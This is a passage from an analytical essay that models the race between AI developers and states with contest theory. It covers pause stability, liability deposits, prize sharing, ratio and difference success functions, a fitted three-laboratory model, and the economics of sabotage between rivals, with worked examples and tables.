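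Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards the ranges where pausing is stable, because people increasingly see loss of control as very costly. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have since founded. But C depends on how costly each state's decision-makers think loss of control would be relative to the value of winning, which polls do not measure. If leaders also came to value victory more highly, C might not rise. A pause between equals would also be stable only if both states saw the danger.

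### Private liability and prize sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and he proposes two ways to change them. The first is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys. It does not cancel out when a player compares deploying with waiting, because waiting avoids it. Before deploying, a player would have to put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and it would forfeit the money if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification.

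If the deposit is F and the player loses it when the AGI proves unsafe, the deployment threshold becomes

V > (I + (1 − p)F)/p

Tan compares this with the choice of a planner who cares equally about both players and so counts the loss twice. The planner deploys only when V exceeds (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p, which is 262.5 in the example. A deposit of 2D, or 1,000, raises the player's threshold from 12.5 to 262.5 as well, and a deposit of 100 raises it to 37.5.

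This formula does not quite match the rule as Tan writes it, in which an uncertified deployer forfeits the deposit whether or not a catastrophe follows. The formula includes this loss only with probability 1 − p. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 200 would be enough. But the planner counts only the two players, and a real catastrophe would also harm everyone else, which is a reason to set a larger deposit.

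Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the deposit as most useful against severe but survivable failures. He argues that it would also deter existential ones, because the same misalignment causes both and a developer cannot tell in advance which it risks. Liability also requires an authority that can collect the deposit and inspectors who can tell a safe AGI from an unsafe one. A government might be able to collect deposits from its own companies, but there is no authority above the United States and China to collect from them. Even a successful scheme would not change the prize, and a player that expected total dominance might think it worth the deposit.

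The second remedy is to share the prize. If the player that does not deploy first gets a share S of the value of a safe AGI, deploying first is worth less, and the threshold becomes

V > I/((1 − 2S)p)

| Share of the other player | Deploys when V exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 47.6% | 262.5 |

The share has to be close to half, because D still cancels and only the cost of deployment deters the player. The suicide region disappears at a share of 47.6%. With D = 10,000, the necessary share is 49.9%. If the players share equally, neither gains by being first, so each can judge whether deployment is worth its risk. Tan suggests erring on the side of sharing too much, since nobody knows p or D and a delay does far less harm than a catastrophe.

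Prize sharing depends on the winner keeping its promise. If the winner would dominate its rival completely, as Tan assumes, the loser could not enforce the agreement. The pledge that Bova and colleagues proposed has the same problem. Prize sharing also requires a prize that players can divide, and profits and medicines are easier to divide than military supremacy.

The two remedies work much better together. In Tan's formulas, either a deposit of 200 or a 40% share alone would raise the threshold to 62.5. Combined, they would raise it to 312.5, above the planner's 262.5. Partial versions of both might therefore be enough, as long as the players believe the authority will take the deposit and the winner will share.

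## When the link between effort and winning is unknown

Most of the examples so far have used the ratio form. No race to AGI has ever finished, so nobody knows whether computing power or haste turns into victory in this way. The main alternative is the difference form, or logit contest, in which the gap between the efforts determines the odds. With two rivals it gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

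where k is the decisiveness. With r = 1 and k = 0.1, the two forms give the leader these chances of winning:

| Efforts | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 67% | 62% |
| 110 and 105 | 51% | 62% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 73% |
| 200 and 100 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

Once both rivals spend over 100, a lead of 5 adds much less to the chance of winning in the ratio form, but as much as before in the difference form. The value of k also depends on the units. If effort is measured in millions of dollars instead of billions, k has to fall from 0.1 to 0.0001 to describe the same contest, while r stays the same.

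Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the difference form because he thought the ratio form described many conflicts badly. In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends any amount. In the difference form with k = 0.1, a side that spends nothing against an opponent that spends 10 still wins 27% of the time, or keeps 27% of the prize if the two divide it. He had in mind countries that surrender but keep something because the victor finds it costly to locate and seize all the spoils.

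His other reason was that armies gain most from reinforcements when the two sides are nearly equal. In the difference form, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning most when the efforts are equal. In the ratio form, it helps most when one's own effort is close to zero if r = 1, and when it is about 79% of the rival's effort if r = 3.

### What each form assumes

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from general requirements, or axioms. The most important one, independence from irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two rivals to depend only on their own efforts. If company A is twice as likely to win as company B, it must still be twice as likely after company C enters, provided A and B keep their efforts the same. This is doubtful if C copies B's approach, since C would then reduce B's chances by a larger proportion than A's. Jia,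 Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, note that some empirical research finds the axiom fails in many real contests.

With this axiom, and if rivals who make the same effort have the same chance, the formula becomes

p₁ = f(x₁) / (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …)

for some increasing function f. One more axiom then selects f.

- In the ratio form, multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances. This requires f(x) = x^r.
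- In the difference form, adding the same amount to everyone's effort changes nobody's chances. This requires f(x) = e^(kx), because f(x + D)/f(x) must then be the same at every x.

Someone who finds both axioms too strict can use a mixture of the two. *New contest success functions*, a 2014 working paper, characterises a family of formulas that satisfy such a mixture.

Jia and colleagues also point out that the ratio form is mathematically the same as the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a system's capability, and the gap in points determines who wins. The difference form then holds for capability and the ratio form for computing power. So which form suits AI depends on what counts as effort.

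The way luck enters the contest is another guide to which form fits. If a rival's performance is its effort plus a random amount, with a suitable distribution, the difference form follows. If its performance is its effort multiplied by a random amount, the ratio form follows. The ratio form with r = 1 also describes a search by trial and error. Suppose one company runs 20 experiments and its rival runs 10, all with the same prospects, and the best result wins. The first company wins two thirds of the time, because each of the 30 experiments is equally likely to produce the best result. Jia and colleagues report that Baye and Hoppe proved a general version of this result for innovation contests. AI research that consists of many small experiments would resemble this case more than a race to complete one enormous training run would.

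### Is a six-month lead worth the same at every stage?

Gan, whose three-laboratory model appeared earlier, applies the difference form to the times at which laboratories reach very advanced AI. In his main scenario, a laboratory six months ahead of a single rival would win 61% of the time, whether the two arrive after 12 and 18 months or after 60 and 66. If the odds depended instead on the ratio of the arrival times, with r = 1, the earlier laboratory would win 60% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

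A lead may become more valuable over time if, as in the earlier example of compounding leads, the same delay comes to mean a wider gap in capability. This happens in Gan's model, where capability runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A laboratory that has worked at full speed for six months is at 0.10, so it is 0.10 ahead of one that is just starting. When the leader finishes, after 18 months, a laboratory six months behind on the same path is only at 0.29, a gap of 0.71. Gan's contest depends only on the final dates, so the widening gap does not affect his results, but it would matter in a contest where rivals could use a capability lead along the way.

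Estimates of decisiveness based on today's leads, which last weeks or months and leave room for several companies, may therefore be too low near AGI. They might still be about right if customers can always switch to the next model. Neither form can represent a change in decisiveness, because r and k are constants.

### Results that depend on the form

When two equal rivals compete for a prize of V and spend the same amount, the difference form implies that one more unit of effort raises a rival's expected winnings by kV/4, however much they already spend. If kV is 4 or less, that unit costs at least as much as it brings in, so neither spends anything. In Hirshleifer's example, k = 0.04 and V = 100, so each rival spends nothing and has an expected payoff of 50. In the ratio form, both spending nothing can't be an equilibrium, because the smallest effort against an opponent that spends nothing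 raises a rival's chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

If kV exceeds 4, each rival gains by spending more whenever their efforts are equal. With k = 0.05 and V = 100, the best reply to any effort below about 42 is to spend about 19 more. Above that, spending nothing is better, which lets the opponent cut its effort, and the cycle starts again. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proved that a contest between two rivals always has exactly one equilibrium, though the rivals may have to choose their effort at random. In this example, each spends nothing 40% of the time and 35.5 otherwise. Together they spend 43 on average, and each expects a payoff of 28.6.

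Spending jumps from nothing at k = 0.04 to 43% of the prize at k = 0.05, while the same 25% increase in r raises spending by 25% in the ratio form. For higher k, *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) gives an upper bound on equal rivals' expected payoffs, which is 2/k each when there are two rivals. With k = 0.1 and a prize of 100, neither can expect a payoff above 20, so together they spend at least 60% of the prize. As k grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, as the ratio form does when r grows without limit.

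In the ratio form, equal rivals spend the same share of any prize, but in the difference form that share can change with the size of the prize. With k = 0.04, raising the prize from 100 to 125 raises total spending from nothing to about 54. A modest rise in how much rivals expect AGI to be worth could therefore move them from spending little to spending heavily.

Unequal rivals spend less under both forms, but in the difference form the weaker one may spend nothing. By Ewerhart's result, a rival has no reason to spend if it values the prize below 4/k, which is 80 when k = 0.05. So if rival 1 values the prize at 100 and rival 2 at 60, rival 2 never spends anything, while rival 1 spends 19 and wins 72% of the time. In Hirshleifer's example, the rivals value the prize at 400 and 100, with k = 0.04. The first spends 65.8 and wins 93% of the time, while the second spends nothing and has an expected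 payoff of 6.7. In the ratio form with r = 1, they would spend 64 and 16, and the first would win 80% of the time.

| Prize of 100 | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals have an equilibrium in fixed efforts | If r is at most 2 | Only with no effort, if k is at most 0.04 |
| Share of the prize equal rivals spend | 50% at r = 1, 100% at r = 2 | 0% at k = 0.04, 43% at k = 0.05 |
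| Total effort if rival 2 values the prize at 60 | 37.5 at r = 1 | 19 at k = 0.05 |
| Weaker rival certain to spend nothing | Never | Yes, if it values the prize little enough |

Between these extremes, Ewerhart describes an "insurgency", in which the stronger side spends a fixed amount and the weaker side alternates at random between spending nothing and outspending the stronger side in a surprise attack. A small developer that stays quiet for years and then gambles on one huge training run would behave like this. Ewerhart and Sun (2024) found in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that when a fairly indecisive contest has more than two rivals, at most one rival is active.

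Several earlier conclusions do not depend on the form of the link between effort and winning. Risk-neutral rivals who are equally uninformed about the prize's value still behave as if the prize were certain to have its average value, and they still compete for the gap between winning and losing. The loss in Tan's model also still cancels out, because it strikes a player whatever the player does.

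Polborn's result that halving the risk at every level of looseness leaves the danger unchanged is more fragile. With the difference form in place of the ratio form, again with V = 100, D = 1,000 and k = 0.1, two players can settle on a catastrophe probability of

F = 1 − 420f

where f is the risk that each unit of looseness adds, and on complete restraint if this is negative. If a unit adds 0.3 percentage points, they restrain themselves completely. If it adds 0.2 points, the best equilibrium carries a 16% risk, and if it adds 0.1 points the risk is 58%. So safer technology now makes the race more dangerous. In the ratio form, each further unit of looseness brings a smaller advantage than the last, which slows the players down. In the difference form, it brings as large an advantage at 500 as at 5.

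Hirshleifer's peaceful outcome assumes constant costs and a prize that exists whether or not anyone competes for it. He notes that if costs rise with effort, both rivals can settle on fixed, positive levels of effort. The assumption about the prize suits a fight over territory better than a race for AGI, which won't exist unless someone builds it.

### When nobody may win

A simple change to the formula allows for failure:

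p₁ = x₁ / (s + x₁ + x₂)

Here s measures how hard the prize is to win. Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the effort of a third contestant, Nature, whose victory means that neither rival gets anything. The difficulty term b in the earlier example of an intermediate prize did the same job. With V = 100, two equal rivals behave as follows:

| Difficulty s | Effort of each | Chance that nobody wins | Expected payoff of each |
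|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 17% | 17.2 |
| 50 | 15.5 | 62% | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A little difficulty barely reduces effort, but it lowers the rivals' payoffs by almost a third. Each rival gains less by reducing the other's chance of winning, but its effort now also reduces the chance that neither wins. Once s reaches V, searching is not worthwhile, so zero effort is possible in a version of the ratio form too.

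A stalemate is a different kind of failure. Suppose both rivals build advanced AI, but one wins only if its performance beats the other's by a clear margin. Jia (2009), whose work the review by Jia and colleagues describes, derived a formula for this case:

p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + cx₂)

where c is above 1. If c = 2, two equal rivals each win a third of the time and draw a third of the time, however much they spend. With V = 100 each spends 22, against 25 when somebody always wins. More effort makes an unsolved problem likelier to yield, but it does nothing to end a stalemate between equals. If AGI brings dominance only to a developer far ahead of its rivals, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think plausible, the second formula is the better description.

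### Whether data could settle it

Economists have tried to estimate success functions from sports, wars and laboratory games. Jia and colleagues describe three difficulties that would also affect any estimate for AI.

Researchers rarely observe effort, so they use substitutes such as casualties in civil wars or the number of soldiers in battle. Errors in these substitutes bias estimates of how effort affects winning. Computing power would be a similar substitute for effort in AI rivalry, and would miss talent and safety shortcuts.

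Results also affect effort. A basketball team that is far ahead rests its best players, so winning lowers its effort. Jia's study of the American professional league therefore excluded games with a lead of at least 20 points after three quarters, and games after 31 March, when teams may already know their final standing. AI developers constantly adjust their spending to their position, so excluding those observations would remove most of the data.

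Finally, the competing forms fit the same data about equally well. Burke and Zinnes found in 1965 that a version with normally distributed luck predicted several data sets considerably better than the logit. A year later, Hohle found the logit more accurate on all six of his data sets. Jia and colleagues call the ratio, logit and normal versions "practically indistinguishable with data", though they think Bayesian comparison could help tell them apart.

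If researchers in the opening example saw only contests of 10 against 5, and the leader won 67% of them, a ratio model with r = 1 and a difference model with k = 0.139 would fit equally well. Only contests on another scale could separate the two. At 110 against 105, the leader would win 51% of the time under the ratio model and 67% under the difference model. The AI contest that matters is on a scale where there are no results yet.

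Existing records may not be enough even to rank the contestants. Estimation requires that, however the contestants are split into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. If topping Epoch AI's capability index counts as winning, the split between American and Chinese developers fails this test, because no Chinese model has led the index.

### Fitting decisiveness to a scenario

Without data, a modeller can assume how rivals behave and calculate the decisiveness that would explain it. Gan does this for three laboratories. They start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. With 50% on capability research, getting from start to finish takes 18 months.

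Delay lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent with dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the risk of the longer exposure at the speeds he compares.

Laboratory 1's payoff is

U₁ = S e^(−δT₁) (p₁V + B)

Here S is the probability that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, T₁ is the month in which laboratory 1 finishes, and δ is the rate at which it discounts the future, 0.25% a month. The winner gets a commercial prize V, and every surviving laboratory is worth B anyway. The chance of winning the prize follows the difference form, with earlier dates in place of larger efforts:

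p₁ = e^(−kT₁) / (e^(−kT₁) + e^(−kT₂) + e^(−kT₃))

The laboratories are restrained by danger, not by a separate cost of effort. Danger rises with speed, so it acts like the rising costs that Hirshleifer mentioned. This lets equal laboratories settle on a fixed positive effort even though the contest has the difference form.

Suppose B = 100 and V = 300, all three laboratories are level, and the catastrophe risk is 75%. Laboratory 1 considers arriving a month later.

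- With k = 0.075, its chance of the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, so surviving is worth about 195 to it instead of 200. Discounting takes off a little more, for a total loss of about 2.7%.
- Its own research produces a third of the danger. A month's delay raises the chance that everyone survives from 25% to about 25.7%, which increases its expected payoff by roughly 2.8%.

Gain and loss balance, apart from rounding, so the laboratory has no reason to slow down or speed up. Gan states the general condition using the value of a month, M. This is the amount by which a month's delay by all laboratories would reduce the cumulative danger H, where the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). With N laboratories, racing settles where

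M = Nδ + k(N − 1)π

and π = V/(V + NB) is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half. The right-hand side is the hurdle a month's delay must clear before a laboratory will accept it. With three laboratories it is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule that set one research share for all of them, to maximise their joint payoff, would accept any month worth more than 0.25%.

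Gan chose k = 0.075 a month because it makes 50% the share that racing laboratories pick. A one-year lead then multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by 2.5, and gives it a 55% chance of the prize against two rivals who are level with each other. Changing k while keeping everything else the same gives:

| Decisiveness k | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds | Research share | Months taken | Catastrophe risk |
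|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.6 times | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| 0.075 | 2.5 times | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 0.15 | 6 times | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Doubling the decisiveness adds only six percentage points to the risk, because laboratories hit a ceiling once they have no computing power left for customers. Halving the decisiveness removes 26 points, so it is a more promising target for policy than the risk at the top of the range might suggest.

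The common rule's 6% risk requires arrival to take 69 months, with only 0.06% of computing power going to capability research. That share is enough because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so it grows almost 3,000-fold by month 69. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve is 47%.

### The contest and the shared danger

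Gan also removes the two forces behind the race one at a time: the prize, and each laboratory's neglect of the danger it adds for the others.

| What a laboratory responds to | Hurdle per month | Research share | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the danger it adds | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the danger it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
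| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Ignoring two thirds of the danger triples the hurdle and the prize raises it elevenfold. These effects multiply, so together they raise it 33-fold. The share of the risk attributed to the contest therefore depends on which effect is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If laboratories already count all the danger they add, removing the prize closes only 39%. The 65% attributed to the contest earlier is the average of these two figures.

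If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second. Each month of delay then reduces the danger by less, 1.7% instead of 8.3%, so a weaker contest is enough to explain why laboratories would not slow down. By Gan's condition, k drops to about 0.01 a month, and a one-year lead multiplies the odds by only 1.1. An observer who did not know whether the risk was 25% or 75% therefore could not tell whether a year's lead hardly matters or more than doubles the odds.

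### What the fit can and cannot establish

Gan took the 75% risk, the 18 months and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The same example gave him the 40% risk under strict safety rules, which he uses to set how fast safety research reduces risk. He treats these numbers as illustrative judgments, and he imposed the 50% research share himself, so the model cannot be evidence that laboratories will race at this speed. It does show that if they did race at this speed and faced this much danger, discounting and neglect of the shared danger would not be enough to explain it.

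Even if the targets were right, they would determine only the product kπ, at 0.0375, because a weak contest for a large prize produces the same race as a decisive contest for a small one.

| Prize V compared with B | Prize share π | Decisiveness k | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 0.15 | 6 times |
| 3 times as large | 50% | 0.075 | 2.5 times |
| 9 times as large | 75% | 0.05 | 1.8 times |

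Gan assumed the middle row. Someone who watched the laboratories race at this pace could not tell which row was true. A policy that made leads less decisive, such as making it easier for customers to switch, would change k, while a tax on the winner's profits would change π.

No value of k fits some assumptions, such as a journey of less than about 13 months. Packing the same total danger into less time makes each month riskier, so slowing down saves less. With a nine-month journey, a laboratory whose rivals put 50% into research would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it can, and 50% is worse than any nearby share. The median forecasts Gan cites for the journey's length run from 9 to 18 months, so some of them fall in the range where no k fits. If k stays at 0.075, laboratories facing a journey of 9 or 12 months race at the 95% ceiling. The failure to fit therefore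 affects the assumed 50% share but does not remove the incentive to race.

The fit fails for a different reason when the risk at full speed is below about 12%. At 10%, a month's delay is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that discounting and the neglect of shared danger already require. Laboratories would then put more than 50% into research even if they gained nothing from speed. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, which is also below 12%. Gan argues that the risk in his model should be higher than such estimates because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed.

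There is also no k that fits when the safety-rule target is above about 49%, or when more than about 79% of the danger comes from having advanced systems in use rather than from training new ones. Both conditions make delay less useful.

### One laboratory's restraint and open publication

When one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Partial restraint achieves less than a third of what a common rule at the same level would. If one laboratory goes down to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

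With three laboratories, if one slows down a little, the others also slow slightly when the prize is more than three times B, and speed up when it is less. In Gan's main case the prize is exactly three times B, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others, but a large one does.

A voluntary promise by all three laboratories to keep to the common rule's pace would also break down. At that pace, a month's delay is worth 0.25% and each laboratory's hurdle is 8.3%, so each would gain by speeding up. An agreement that covers safety checks but not speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, does not lower the hurdle.

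Publishing research does lower the hurdle. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and arrive together, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also move everyone's arrival date and the shared danger in the same proportion, so each would weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The hurdle would fall to 0.25%, and on average the laboratories would do as little capability research as under the common rule.

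This result agrees with the earlier finding that spillovers reduce effort when they help the loser more than the winner, but it depends on the spillover being complete and immediate. A laboratory that published four months late, about how far open-weight models now trail closed ones, would keep odds 1.35 times as good as each rival's at the fitted k. Keeping findings private would also restore the incentive to speed up. Gan's model also leaves out developers in other countries, who can use published findings without publishing anything in return.

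## When the effect of sabotage is unknown

So far, a rival has improved its chances only by raising its own performance. It could also spend on sabotage, which lowers the other side's performance. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if a state should race to AGI, it has reason to slow its competitors as well as to avoid restraining itself. How much it would spend on sabotage depends on how well sabotage works, how much it costs and how fast a victim recovers, none of which is known for AI.

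*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys the economics of sabotage. Its general model assumes only that a rival's chance of winning never falls when it sabotages more and never rises when it is sabotaged more. Numerical results require a more specific assumption, and two reasonable ones lead to different conclusions about whether sabotage displaces research.

### Sabotage that divides

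Let x be a rival's spending on research and s its spending on sabotage. Suppose that sabotage divides the victim's research by 1 + Ts, where T is the effectiveness of sabotage. With T = 0.1, spending 10 on sabotage halves the value of the other side's research. In the ratio form with r = 1, rival 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = x₁(1 + Ts₁) / (x₁(1 + Ts₁) + x₂(1 + Ts₂))

because halving the other side's research improves the odds as much as doubling one's own. Rival 1's payoff is p₁V − x₁ − s₁. When the rivals are equal, they stop adding to research and sabotage where

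V/(4x) = 1 and VT/(4(1 + Ts)) = 1

So each spends V/4 on research, as it would without sabotage, and V/4 − 1/T on sabotage. If T is below 4/V, sabotage is not worth its cost. With V = 100:

| Effectiveness T | Research of each | Sabotage of each | Research that survives | Total spending | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 or less | 25 | 0 | 25 (if nobody sabotages) | 50 | 25 |
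| 0.1 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 24 | 1 | 98 | 1 |

If T = 0.1 and only one rival gave up sabotage, that rival would do best to spend about 16.6 on research, and its payoff would fall from 10 to 4.4.

Research spending does not change, but sabotage destroys most of its value. The surviving research is worth 1/T, whatever the prize. If V rises to 1,000 with T = 0.1, each rival spends 250 on research and 240 on sabotage, and the surviving research is still worth 10. Amegashie (2013), in an overview also called *Sabotage in Contests*, reports a similar pattern from his model of rivals who first raise each other's costs and then compete. Above a certain prize, productive effort stops growing and all further spending goes to sabotage.

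Sabotage leads rivals to spend almost the whole prize because it makes the contest more decisive. A rival can increase both x and 1 + Ts, so its odds grow roughly with the square of its spending, as they do when r = 2. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu, Riyanto and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-player contest of this type is equivalent to an ordinary ratio-form contest with a more complicated cost function.

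In their textbook chapter *Sabotage*, Beviá and Corchón (2024) note that rivals may have a strong incentive for sabotage when a contest responds strongly to effort. In the example, the threshold is 4/(rV), so it falls from 0.04 to 0.02 when r rises from 1 to 2.

### Sabotage that subtracts

Suppose each unit of sabotage removes T units of the victim's research, and the difference form decides who wins. With constant costs, rivals did not settle on positive efforts in this form, so let the cost be half the square of total spending, (x + s)²/2.

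When the rivals are level, one more unit of research adds kV/4 to a rival's expected winnings, and one more unit of sabotage adds T times as much. Both cost the same, so each rival spends only on whichever adds more. It spends kV/4 on research if T is below 1 and TkV/4 on sabotage if T is above 1.

With V = 100 and k = 0.04, each rival does 1 unit of research if T = 0.5 and 2 units of sabotage if T = 2. If T = 1, each rival's research and sabotage add up to 1 unit, split in any way. Amegashie finds the same indeterminacy in a model where the rival with the higher output wins. A rival's output is its own effort minus the other's sabotage, plus luck.

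When T = 2, neither rival does any research, yet each loses 4 units of it to sabotage and one of them still wins the prize. This makes sense only if the rivals have earlier work to lose. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) avoids this problem by preventing sabotage from pushing effective effort below zero. With that limit, sabotaging a rival that has done no research would achieve nothing. But if both rivals went back to research, sabotage would be worthwhile again, so neither choice is stable.

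### Why the two examples disagree

The examples differ in how sabotage acts, the contest success function and the cost of effort. The next table varies these features, with V = 100, k = 0.04 and T = 2 throughout.

| Sabotage | Form | Cost | Research without sabotage | Research with sabotage | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides | Ratio | Constant | 25 | 25 | 24.5 |
| Divides | Ratio | Half the square of total spending | 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
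| Subtracts | Difference | Half the square of total spending | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Subtracts | Difference | Half the square of each, added | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracts | Ratio | Constant for research, half the square for sabotage | 25 | 29 | 2 |

When sabotage divides the target's research, each further unit adds less than the one before, so a rival that sabotages still does some research. When sabotage subtracts from the target's research, a unit of it is always worth T units of research to equal rivals, so they spend on only one of the two if both come out of the same budget.

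With separate costs, sabotage doesn't displace research in either form. In the last row, which follows the costs in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, it raises research, because each rival does 4 extra units to replace the 4 that the other destroys. So the effect on research depends heavily on whether research and sabotage share a budget. The rows with separate costs fit a state that funds the two from different budgets better than a company that has to choose between them.

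The effect of the prize also differs between the examples. If sabotage divides, the threshold for its effectiveness is 4/V, so a larger prize makes even weak sabotage worthwhile, and an almost infinite prize would make sabotage nearly certain. If sabotage subtracts, the threshold is 1 whatever the prize.

The effect of dividing the prize more evenly therefore depends on whether sabotage divides a rival's research or subtracts from it. Suppose the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, so the gap is 40. If sabotage divides and T = 0.1, each rival now spends 10 on research and nothing on sabotage. Each rival's surviving research is worth 10, the same as when the winner took everything, but total spending falls from 80 to 20. If sabotage subtracts and T = 2, the smaller gap cuts sabotage from 2 to 0.8.

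### When sabotage can stop anyone from winning

Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that every model of sabotage they reviewed fixes the overall probability that somebody wins, though a patent race may have no winner. The race to AGI may not have one either. Adding the difficulty term from the previous section, with a value of 10, to the example where sabotage divides gives:

| Effectiveness T | Research of each | Sabotage of each | Chance that nobody wins |
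|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.3 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 24% |
| 1 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 57% |

Sabotage is much lower than the 15 and 24 in the earlier table because part of what a victim loses now goes to nobody. But it does more damage to the project as a whole. When sabotage is highly effective, failure is the most likely outcome, even though each rival spends less on sabotage than when T = 0.1.

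### Unknown effectiveness, cost and recovery

Amegashie noted in 2013 that no contest model with incomplete information had dealt with sabotage, but simple cases are easy to work out. In the earlier example where sabotage divides and somebody always wins, if both rivals know only that T is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, each spends 7.5 on sabotage, compared with 15 if T were certain to be 0.1. If they could learn T before spending, each would spend 0 or 20, an average of 10.

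The average value of T determines whether anyone sabotages, but uncertainty about T reduces how much they do. This is because, if sabotage turns out to work well, the first few units do most of the damage. If there is a 10% chance that a tiny amount would ruin the victim and a 90% chance that sabotage does nothing, each rival spends only 2.5. When sabotage subtracts, uncertainty does not reduce it. Rivals choose 2 units whether T is certain to be 2 or equally likely to be 0 or 4.

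Uncertainty about the cost of sabotage can be treated as uncertainty about its effectiveness. If each unit of sabotage costs c instead of 1, spending on sabotage in the dividing example becomes V/4 − c/T, so only the ratio of cost to effectiveness matters. A weak, cheap method therefore has the same effect as a strong one that is proportionally more expensive.

A static model leaves out recovery, but we can include it by letting T shrink over time. Suppose that sabotage subtracts, that T is 4 at first, and that the victim repairs half of the remaining damage every six months. Sabotage a year before the contest ends then has an effective T of 1, which makes it as good as research. It is better than research only if it happens later than that. Two rivals who agreed about the effect of sabotage could therefore disagree about whether to use it if they expected AGI at different times.

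Data are unlikely to settle much of this. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport, because people rarely record it. *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019) later studied 511 real contests in which about 75,000 people rated each other's work. It estimates that sabotage and self-promotion might have influenced the outcome of up to 12% of the contests and 25% of the close ones. These figures show that sabotage can matter, but they don't measure how well it would work between AI developers.

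### More than two rivals

If one of three rivals sabotages another, the third benefits without any effort of its own. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that this benefit to others makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, one that occurs mainly when there are few contestants. He also found that sabotage may raise total effort and dissipation compared with a contest where it is impossible.

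The example where sabotage divides shows both effects. With V = 100, the lowest T at which a rival would begin to sabotage, if nobody else did, is:

| Rivals | Lowest effectiveness at which sabotage pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.73 |

With T = 1, each of three rivals spends 22.2 on research and 10.1 on sabotage, split between the other two, for a combined total of 97. Two rivals would spend 98, so adding a third slightly lowers the total. If sabotage were impossible, adding a third would raise the total from 50 to 66.7.

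These numbers are for equal rivals. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when there are three or more rivals, the others usually sabotage the most able one, because it is the biggest obstacle to each of them. The most able rival may then stay out of the contest or hide its strength early on. With two rivals the pattern is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that the more productive one might not be attacked more, and that sabotage can be greater when the two are close in productivity.

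*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that awarding several prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants. So if coming second in AI is nearly as good as winning, lower-ranked developers may face more sabotage than the leader.

### Sabotage and a shared catastrophe

Sabotage may also change the probability q of a catastrophe that costs every rival D. The payoff becomes

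U₁ = (1 − q)p₁V − qD − x₁ − s₁

Suppose that q is 20% without sabotage, and that each unit of sabotage by either rival lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, raises it by the same amount or leaves it alone. With V = 100, T = 0.1 and sabotage that divides, the rivals do the following:

| Effect of sabotage on the risk | Sabotage of each if D = 300 | Risk if D = 300 | Sabotage of each if D = 600 | Risk if D = 600 |
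|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | 22.5 | 15.5% | 55 | 9% |
| None | 10 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| Raises it | 4.6 | 20.9% | 2.1 | 20.4% |

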